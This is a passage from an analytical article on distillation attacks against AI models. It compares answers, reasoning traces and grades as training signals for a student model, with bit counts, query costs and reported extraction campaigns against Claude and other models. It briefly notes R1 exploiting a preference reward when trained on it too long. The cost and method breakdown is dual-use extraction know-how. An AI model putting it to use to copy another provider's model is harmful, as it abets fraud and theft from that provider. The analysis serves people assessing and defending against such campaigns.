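RL suits the easier problems because the base model can already solve many of them and mainly needs to become more reliable. AIME problems are much harder, and R1's traces may contain methods for solving them that the base model would rarely find on its own. Another possible explanation is that Javaheri and colleagues' limit of 2,048 tokens per answer cut off some solutions from R1's students, which had learned from examples averaging more than 5,000 tokens.

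The two experiments also differed in what the students could copy. DeepSeek's student learned from 800,000 outputs of a 671-billion-parameter model, so it benefited from RL done on a much larger model. The students in the 2026 study learned from one solution to each of several thousand questions, mostly from a 14B teacher. Javaheri and colleagues tried using a 14B student of R1 to teach a 7B model. The result was worse, but the token limit makes it hard to interpret.

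Mistral's report *Magistral* (2025) fills some of the gap between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Its researchers trained a 24B model in all three ways, using traces from a larger Mistral model that had learned to reason through RL alone:

| Test | Traces only | RL only | Traces, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
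| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

Neither training on traces nor RL was clearly better alone, even on AIME, so DeepSeek's large gap does not hold for all models of this size. Combining them gave the best results on every benchmark except GPQA, where the combination matched RL alone.

Another of Mistral's experiments is closer to what an attacker would do. The researchers fine-tuned the larger model, Mistral Medium 3, on about 1.3 million R1 outputs from public datasets and then ran RL on their hardest problems. RL added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and about 5 on LiveCodeBench, which brought the model level with R1 in mathematics and code. The model's GPQA score fell from 72.9 to 71.0.

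RL can also make a student model better than its source. In *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), NVIDIA's largest model came close to R1 after fine-tuning on R1's traces but exceeded it only after RL. DeepSeek did not apply RL to its own distilled models but said that doing so could improve them substantially.

### Starting without copied traces

Copied traces are not strictly necessary. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any supervised fine-tuning, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model already answered enough questions correctly to avoid the hardest part of the cold start. If its successes were spread evenly, a 15.6% success rate would produce a group with both right and wrong answers for 93% of questions. DeepSeek's earlier attempts with 7B and 16B models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

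R1's cold-start data came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled several traces for each of several thousand prompts and kept those that were correct and readable. People rewrote some in a more conversational style, and a language model rewrote others following their examples. The data was mainly meant to make the reasoning pleasant to read. After fine-tuning on this data alone, an early version of R1 scored 59.0 on AIME, well below R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. The first round of RL raised the score to 74.0, and later training raised it to 79.8.

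R1-Zero is imperfect evidence that a model can learn without copying. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add synthetic data to the base model's pre-training, but that some of the web pages used contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from those indirectly.

In a June 2026 essay, Beren Millidge used R1-Zero to argue that people overstate how much Chinese companies depend on American models. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other models. He thinks copied data mostly provides the cold start, and the large gains come from RL on the model's own rollouts. Without copied data, a developer could sample many attempts, fine-tune the model on the best ones and repeat. Millidge concedes that this uses more computing power. At a success rate of 5%, one correct solution takes an average of 20 attempts; at 0.1%, it takes 1,000.

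The method still fails if the model never succeeds, but developers have other ways to get the first successes. They can pay experts to write solutions, which Millidge says American companies do on a large scale and Chinese companies could do too. They can also choose questions that the model sometimes solves. Mistral sampled 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and removed the problems that were too easy or that the model never solved. It trained a model on the rest, then used that stronger model to filter the full collection again, because filtering with the original model alone would have removed many hard but solvable problems. This left 38,000 of the 501,000 correctly formatted problems. RL on these and a set of programming problems raised Mistral Medium 3's score on AIME 2024 from 26.8 to 73.6 without traces from any other reasoning model.

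Millidge adds that developers usually struggle less with getting the first successes than with unreliable checkers and with building varied tasks that a model can't cheat on. His argument is convincing for mathematics and code, where capable base models already have some success. It is weaker for a new kind of task on which a student fails completely and nobody has written good examples. Copying can save a lot of work in both cases. R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million attempts, while a student of R1 could start from 800,000 finished examples.

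### Which tier comes first

An attacker with a weak student usually collects answers or traces first, because judgements are of little use until the student can produce some good attempts. On tasks where a program can check the result, the attacker doesn't need the target as a grader, and can collect traces once and then do all of the RL without further queries. DeepSeek used programs to score mathematics, code and logic when training R1.

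DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that its own DeepSeek-V3 had compared. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of RL, because training on them for longer encouraged R1 to exploit them. Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest closed models as graders throughout RL, because this would be too expensive and the benefit too small. He also expects copied data to matter less as developers do more RL, because fine-tuning then accounts for a smaller share of the final performance.

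A capable student can sometimes skip the copying and begin with judgements. A rubric gives partial credit, so a group of attempts can produce useful differences in score even if none is fully correct. But when Mistral rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, the model ended up 2% worse on LiveCodeBench than with a pass-or-fail reward, although Mistral discarded only a third as much data. Mistral suspects that the partial rewards also reinforced incorrect solutions.

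## What one query yields at each tier

A query can return a paragraph, a long reasoning trace or a single digit, so the number of queries is a poor guide to what an attacker gained. It helps to measure four things separately: the tokens the attacker receives, the information in the training signal, the improvement in the student model, and the money spent. A change that raises one can leave another unchanged or lower it.

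### Ten thousand queries

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 queries. If the target answers each in 500 tokens, the attacker receives 5 million tokens of training text. If the target also shows its reasoning, at 6,000 tokens per trace, the attacker receives another 60 million. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 6,130 tokens on the questions used in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. If the attacker instead asks the target to mark 10,000 student attempts out of ten, the attacker receives 10,000 numbers.

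A yes-or-no answer gives you one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. A grade with ten possible values carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and a choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit. So 10,000 grades carry at most about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes, and 10,000 pairwise choices carry at most 10,000 bits.

Real grades usually carry less information. A grader that gives half of all attempts a 7 and splits the rest evenly between 6 and 8 conveys 1.5 bits per grade. A rubric with eight yes-or-no verdicts can carry up to 8 bits, but adding the verdicts with equal weights leaves nine possible scores, which carry at most 3.2 bits.

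The training loss gives an upper estimate of the information in text, because it measures how many bits the student would need to memorise the text exactly. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) puts the usual figure at around 1 bit per token. At that rate, the 10,000 answers hold up to 5 million bits. With traces, the total is up to 65 million bits, about 2,000 times as much as the grades. A student needs less information to generalise than to memorise exactly, but how much less is an open question.

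### A fixed amount per attempt

Schulman and Thinking Machines argue that RL yields a roughly fixed amount of information per attempt, while supervised training yields an amount that grows with length. In policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, the basic update from one attempt is

G = A · ∇ log p(attempt)

where A is the advantage and ∇ log p is the direction that makes the attempt more likely. The student wrote the attempt, so the training software can calculate that direction without knowing anything about how the grader scores. Only A depends on the grader. The update therefore can't contain more information about the grader's standards than A does, and if A can take B different values, that is at most log₂ B bits. The limit is the same for an attempt of 200 tokens and one of 200,000.

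Supervised training gives the model a correction at every token of the example. When attempts run to thousands of tokens, RL provides about 1,000 times less information per token. In one of the team's runs, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which comes to 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. At the same rate, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts come to 5.3 million bits. The 4.3 billion tokens DeepSeek used to train its distilled students contain up to about 800 times as much information as R1-Zero's attempts.

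The success rate matters as well, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *bits per sample*. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question with probability p. Showing it the correct answer provides −log₂ p bits. Telling it only whether its own attempt was correct provides at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits from seeing the correct answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail verdict |
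|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, 10,000 verdicts would carry only about 114 bits in total, which is another way to describe the cold-start problem. Verdicts carry more information than answers once the success rate passes 50%, but Patel notes that a model does most of its learning well below that rate, because each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computing.

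Schulman and Thinking Machines acknowledge that the argument has limits. It covers only policy-gradient methods, and another kind of RL might learn much more from an attempt, for instance by predicting how the environment will respond. It also gives only an upper limit on how much a student absorbs.

### When fewer bits teach more

RL is not always the weaker method, even though it gives a model fewer bits. Schulman's team reasoned that if RL teaches a model so little information, a very small change to the model should be enough to hold it. They tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. With as few as 3 million additional parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did as well in RL on two sets of mathematics problems as it did when they trained all its weights. In supervised training, small LoRAs fell behind full training once the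 dataset was too large for them to store.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes) on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. Training used 90,000 attempts, each marked right or wrong.

| Numbers trained | RL | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
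| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The starting score of 76% probably exaggerates the gain. The same paper lists 88.2% for the untrained model under another evaluation, so some of the improvement may be due to answer format. Results on harder tests are more convincing. Training the 13 numbers with RL on competition problems raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters.

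Morris and colleagues attribute this to the way RL separates useful information from noise. Suppose a student makes many attempts at a problem and half of them succeed. Its wording varies at random between the successes and the failures, so updates that concern wording mostly cancel out, while updates that concern a step needed for success add up. A demonstration has no label marking success or failure, so the student has to learn the wording along with the step. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that use websites, where the teacher's text mixes its decisions, such as which button to click, with its phrasing and tone.

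Millidge reaches a similar conclusion in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts uses much the same text as RL and gives a correction for every token, yet works less well. If so, the difference must lie in the training objective. Millidge calls the essay speculative, and he still accepts part of the bits argument. He thinks RL can bring out an ability that is only a few bits away from what the model can already do, but can't teach it a language from scratch.

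Detailed feedback can still help a lot when the details are relevant. As mentioned earlier, Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) found that grading every token took 7–10 times fewer steps than RL. The grader was a copy of the student that had already been trained with RL, so nearly every difference between their token probabilities came from that training.

Token probabilities from an unrelated target can be a poor guide to whether an attempt is correct. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* compared two ways of scoring the same student's attempts at AIME problems. Given one correct attempt and one wrong one, a single rubric score per attempt ranked the correct one higher 90% of the time. The target's average token probability did so only 35% of the time, worse than guessing, even though it drew on thousands of numbers per attempt.

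The same study provides the closest available test of answers against judgements. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B as the target. The scores are averages over four competitions:

| Training signal from the target | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6 |
| Written responses, for fine-tuning | 17.3 |
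| A probability for every token of the student's attempts | 32.8 |
| Rubric scores for the student's attempts | 45.9 |

The rubric method used more queries than fine-tuning. For each problem, it took four responses from the target, one rubric and eight gradings, or 13 calls. Going through all the problems took about 220,000 calls, while fine-tuning needed only the written responses. But the student improved quickly with the rubric method, going from 24% to about 48% on AIME 2024 after 1,600 problems, or about 21,000 calls.

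Training on even one overall score per attempt from the target, GPT-5.2-chat, raised the student from 24.2% to 62.5% on AIME 2024. That took about 136,000 scores, or at most 450,000 bits if each score was a mark out of ten. However, with its thinking mode on, the same student scored 70.4% before training and only 72.5% after, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. The large improvement seems to have come mainly from getting the student to use an ability it already had, much as Millidge would predict.

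RL isn't always the better choice, despite these results. When Javaheri and colleagues trained students on the same questions with distillation and with RL, the two methods usually finished within a few points of each other. Lu's team found that additional traces help less as a student improves. Their 8-billion-parameter student reached 60% on AIME 2024 with 400,000 examples, and they estimated that it would need about 2 million to reach 70%. The developers of Qwen3 used RL to take a similar model from 55.0% to 67.6%, which Lu and Thinking Machines consider comparable in cost to fine-tuning on those 2 million examples.

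### Getting more than one use from a judgement

Unlike an answer or a trace, a grade concerns the student's own attempt. Students that send the same question get much the same answer, whether or not they already knew it, but their grades depend on what each got right or wrong. A grade of a few bits can therefore be enough to show which of a student's behaviours to keep.

Used directly, 10,000 grades last for only 39 updates, with eight attempts per problem and 32 problems per update. That is a short training run, but it may still bring a noticeable improvement, since the student's AIME score in the rubric experiment had doubled after 50 updates.

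A reward model removes this limit. Once trained on 10,000 comparisons, it can score 128,000 attempts over 500 updates, or ten times as many, without another query. Ye and colleagues trained their discriminator on 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat. They made two passes through the prompts, with eight attempts per prompt in each pass, so the discriminator scored 3.2 million attempts, or 16 for every query.

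The additional scores contain no new information about the target, because everything the reward model learned about the target's preferences came from the original 10,000 bits. The rest of its ability to score responses comes from the language model it was trained from, which had already learned many of the qualities that make a response good. The comparisons mainly determine which of those qualities it rewards.

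How well this works depends on the task. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared preference data from models and from people at equal cost. Model-written preferences produced high win rates for as little as $200–400. Human preferences matched them on helpfulness only at budgets about 100 times larger, and never matched them on summarisation. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per label, $200 would buy more than 20,000 comparisons.

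A reward model built from the target's answers did much worse on competition mathematics. With GPT-5.2-chat as the target, Hong and colleagues' discriminator method raised the student's AIME score by only 3 points, compared with 38 for direct scores. They suspect the discriminator could tell the target's solutions from the student's so easily that it gave all the student's attempts similar scores. A reward model trained on actual grades might do better, but this experiment didn't include one.

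### Answers, summaries and traces from the same inputs

The best controlled comparison of answers and reasoning comes from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's 2026 paper, *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*. They sent the same 10,000 questions on mathematics, science, programming and logic to two targets, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different parts of the output, using the same training settings each time. They also reconstructed reasoning traces by using a model trained on a small open model's reasoning to write plausible steps for each of the target's answers.

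The table gives accuracy in per cent. JEEBench has questions in physics, chemistry and mathematics, and LCB is LiveCodeBench.

| Training text | Qwen MATH-500 | Qwen JEEBench | Qwen LCB | Llama MATH-500 | Llama JEEBench | Llama LCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 16.6 | 13.1 |
| R1: answers | 61.0 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 44.0 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| R1: summaries and answers | 63.0 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 45.8 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
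| R1: reconstructed traces | 71.8 | 36.3 | 30.9 | 50.2 | 24.2 | 8.8 |
| R1: true traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini: answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini: summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini: reconstructed traces | 73.2 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 10.2 |
| Small open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 11.3 | 9.1 |

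Training on answers often lowered the students' scores. R1's answers lowered Qwen's score on all three tests, and GPT-5.4 mini's answers cut Llama's score on MATH-500 from 42.1 to 13.0. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov think Qwen's developers had already optimised it for MATH-500, so almost any new training could disturb what it had learned. The near-zero programming scores seem more likely to come from students no longer writing code in the expected form than from a loss of programming ability.

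More text does not always produce a better student, as the summaries show most clearly. GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and adding them to the answers lowered Qwen's MATH-500 score from 68.4 to 19.8. The paper's example may partly explain the drop, because its summary describes what the model intends to do but contains none of the calculations. Summaries that another model wrote from R1's traces helped slightly.

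R1's true traces were the best material overall, but their value varied a lot between tests. They raised Qwen's JEEBench score by 15 points but its MATH-500 score by only 1, and they made Llama worse at programming.

Reconstructed traces recovered much of the benefit. They also beat the small open model's own traces in most cases, so the target's output must have contributed something. Its contribution is less clear when the open model is strong. With R1 in place of the small model, traces reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output brought Qwen to 76.0 on MATH-500 and 43.7 on JEEBench. R1's own traces, which required no queries to GPT-5.4 mini, brought Qwen to 72.2 and 43.7, and Llama did better with them than with the reconstructed traces on both tests. An attacker who can already run a model as strong as the target may gain very little from querying it.

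The number of queries mattered too. In the same setting, with R1 as the helper, Qwen's results were:

| Queries | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 28.3 |
| 5,000 | 67.0 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| 15,000 | 80.8 | 44.5 |

The improvement per query is not fixed, even with one target and one student. On JEEBench, the first 5,000 queries raised the student's score by 10.5 points, and the last 5,000 raised it by less than one. On MATH-500, the student scored lower after the first 5,000 queries than with no training.

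### What a query costs

Providers charge separately for the tokens they receive and the tokens the model writes:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov paid $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 mini. Their 10,000 queries cost $173.28, or 1.7 cents each. If a typical question was 200 tokens long, the questions cost $1.50 in total, and the rest paid for about 3,800 output tokens per query, including reasoning the researchers never saw.

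At the same prices, 10,000 queries in the running example would cost:

| Request | Input tokens per query | Output tokens per query | Input cost | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning | 200 | 500 | $1.50 | $22.50 |
| Answer after 6,000 tokens of reasoning | 200 | 6,500 | $1.50 | $292.50 |
| Grade for a 500-token answer | 1,000 | 10 | $7.50 | $0.45 |
| Grade for an agent's transcript | 100,000 | 10 | $750 | $0.45 |
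| The same, after 6,000 tokens of reasoning | 100,000 | 6,010 | $750 | $270.45 |

If the provider hides the trace, the second row yields only 5 million tokens, the same as the first. They cost $294, about twelve times as much, although the answers may be better.

Grading reverses the usual balance between input and output, because the grader has to read the whole attempt but may write only a number or, in the method of Shen and colleagues, a single "yes" or "no". Output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens here, so input accounts for most of the bill whenever the grader reads more than six tokens for each one it writes. For a transcript of 100,000 tokens, input makes up almost the entire cost if the grader gives only a verdict, and 73% if it reasons at length first.

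A million grades would cost about $800 for short answers and $75,000 for these transcripts, even with a small, cheap model as the grader. That supports Lambert's view that using the strongest models as graders throughout RL is too expensive, at least for agentic work. The formula leaves out the cost of the attacker's own computing. The Qwen3 RL run took 17,920 GPU-hours, which could easily cost more than the queries.

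### The three tiers side by side

No published experiment appears to compare all three tiers at equal query counts. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov tested answers and reasoning but not judgements. Hong and colleagues tested answers and judgements, but they used very different numbers of calls for the two and did not test reasoning traces separately.

Equal spending may be a fairer basis for comparison than equal query counts. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning and preference training under the same annotation budget. At the prices above, $24 would buy 10,000 answers, about 800 answers with their traces, 30,000 grades for short answers or 320 grades for long transcripts.

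The table's figures for 10,000 queries come from the running example. The measured results for answers and reasoning come from the same student and target. The result for judgements comes from a different student, a different test and many more queries, so we can't use it to rank judgements against the other two.

| | Answers | Reasoning | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received from 10,000 queries | 5 million tokens | 65 million tokens, including the answers | 10,000 grades or comparisons |
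| Information, at most | About 5 million bits | About 65 million bits | 33,000 bits for grades, 10,000 for comparisons |
| Cost at GPT-5.4 mini's prices | $24 | $294 | $8 for short answers, $750 for long transcripts |
| Later use | Training text | Training text | A reward model that can score new attempts |
| Measured result | Qwen2.5-7B on JEEBench: 28.3 to 21.6 | Qwen2.5-7B on JEEBench: 28.3 to 43.7 | Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024: 24.2 to 62.5, with about 136,000 scores |

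## What reported campaigns collected, and how much it helped

American AI companies began publishing figures on campaigns against their models in February 2026. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which counts exchanges, each roughly a request and the model's response. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

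| Company | Period | Exchanges | What it collected, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning, rubric grades, rewritten answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis; later, reasoning |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |
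| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Responses to its own users' conversations, judgements of some answers |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning on software and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Responses to its own customers, reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, cleaned data, judgements |
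| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Responses to its own customers, reasoning |

The five later counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total, although they cover different periods.

### The reports sorted by tier

MiniMax's campaign in the February report is the clearest case of the first tier. The company collected Claude's work on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

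Anthropic says that by the summer, Moonshot and DeepSeek were also forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and keeping exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests and showed customers Claude's responses as if its own model had written them. This gave Moonshot realistic prompts as well as answers. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude, and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges from data vendors. Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments, and Zhipu used it to write RL tasks, solutions and tests.

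Most of the exchanges in the September report come from a single campaign aimed at the second tier. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, converted it into SFT data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic had described an earlier part of Alibaba's activity in a letter to US lawmakers. According to Lawfare, the letter put it at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September report covers an overlapping period, so adding its figure to the letter's would count some exchanges twice.

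In its first campaign, DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind completed responses, which produced after-the-fact explanations rather than true reasoning traces. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu later obtained some of Claude's hidden traces.

Google's one detailed case also concerns reasoning. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes over 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces. It doesn't name the attacker, but it attributes such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world.

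OpenAI has made several accusations but has given fewer figures. After DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking reasoning traces through the API, as Lambert recounts. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on competition with China. CNAS quotes the company describing a "maturing ecosystem" that adapts to new protections. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

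Only Anthropic's reports describe the third tier, collecting judgements, and they don't count it separately. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against rubrics, which Anthropic describes as using Claude as a reward model for RL. Xiaomi had Claude judge the quality of some answers. Zhipu used it to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data. In one project, Zhipu collected solutions to computer-security challenges from another American company's model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. Claude was grading a second target's work rather than the student's own attempts, so this is closer to data cleaning than to the third tier.

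In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, which is Zhipu's name outside China. They alleged that China-based companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

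### Replies from the companies and from Chinese officials

The accused companies have said little in public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

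China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound". Chinese officials were less dismissive in private, according to a Reuters investigation that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some collection could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

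### What a provider's records can establish

A provider can see each request, the response and details of the account, so it can establish what someone asked for and often who asked. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and found that metadata from Moonshot's accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this because the records are private. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. But Google and OpenAI have reported similar activity on their own services, which makes it hard to doubt that large-scale collection took place.

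Establishing what the attacker trained on is much harder, because the training happens outside the provider's systems. Anthropic says that Alibaba used the traces for three generations of Qwen, but it doesn't publish its evidence for this. It may have learned this from requests to Claude, because some companies also used Claude for programming. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs.

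The counts are also an uncertain guide to how much training data a company obtained. Moonshot forwarded requests partly to serve its customers, and Anthropic says only that it saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected. Some accounts in Alibaba's campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the division between companies may be inexact. On the other hand, the counts leave out undetected campaigns and can't show who later bought a transcript from a reseller. CNAS thinks the true volume is probably far larger.

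Chinese research papers give some details that providers can't see. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Another team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan, trained a smaller model on plans GPT-4o had written for coordinating several AI agents. These papers identify the training data, but they describe research projects and small models rather than the companies' flagship products.

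### Models that identify themselves as the target

Another often-cited kind of evidence comes from the student models themselves. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that tested how readily various models would reveal a foreign origin. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Those two models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus ranked at or near the top of the team's scale of suspected distillation.

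Lambert attributes this behaviour to next-token prediction. A student fine-tuned on the target's text learns groups of tokens that recur in it, which can include the target's name. He thinks reasoning traces are more likely to cause this than answers alone.

A student can also pick up the wrong name by accident. For example, DeepSeek acknowledges that its pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI models, and these may have included OpenAI's name. A correct name doesn't rule out distillation either, because a developer can filter out examples that mention other companies, as the Olmo 3 team did. A wrong name is therefore reasonable evidence that the student trained on some of the target's text, but it doesn't show how the developer got that text, how much there was or whether it helped.

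Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a potentially stronger claim in July 2026, when he said that the US government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider deliberately adds to its model's text, and a student model trained on that text can inherit it. In Cheung's account, Bessent didn't identify the models or the test used to detect the watermarks.

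### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert converted the February counts into tokens by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's 13 million would then total 164–410 billion tokens, which he gives as 150–400 billion. The table applies the same assumption to other campaigns and compares the results with datasets whose size is known or estimated.

| Data | Tokens (billions) |
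|---|---|
| SFT data for DeepSeek's distilled students | 4.3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | about 10 |
| Olmo 3 SFT data | 20 |
| *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* | 45 |
| DeepSeek's exchanges, February report | 1.5–3.8 |
| Moonshot's exchanges, February report | 34–85 |
| MiniMax's exchanges, February report | 130–325 |
| Alibaba's exchanges, May to July | 1,510–3,775 |

Lambert called the Moonshot and MiniMax total substantial and thought it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He wrote that making Olmo 3's dataset ten times larger would be very reasonable. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

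CNAS uses his estimate less carefully. It states that even split among the three companies, the tokens would exceed DeepSeek-R1's SFT data by orders of magnitude, and it puts that data at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal third would be 50–133 billion tokens, or 8–21 times as much. DeepSeek's actual share was smaller than the R1 dataset.

These figures all depend on the number of tokens per exchange. Lambert's range suits long reasoning traces and agentic work, but an ordinary answer might be only a few hundred tokens. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's dataset. Agentic work can also inflate the total. If an agent takes 50 steps and sends the whole conversation back each time, the provider may record 50 exchanges that mostly repeat the same text. Epoch AI suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens,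 or about 7,700 per exchange.

CNAS also applies Lambert's range to the 100,000 prompts Google reported and gets 1–2.5 billion tokens. The attacker probably received fewer, because Google says it protected the reasoning traces, which usually account for most of the tokens.

Under this assumption, Alibaba's collection would be surprisingly large, at 75–190 times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset. Lambert says that SFT datasets have contained on the order of a million prompts, while Alibaba made 151 million exchanges. Perhaps Alibaba collected many responses to each prompt and kept only a few, or much of the traffic was successive steps in the same tasks. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering. Most of the exchanges probably didn't become separate examples in an SFT dataset of the usual size.

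### How much did the collected data help?

CNAS infers from the scale of the campaigns that distillation brought a large benefit. The companies are technically skilled and face fierce competition, so distillation at this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model fits this argument, since the company evidently expected the new model's outputs to be worth having.

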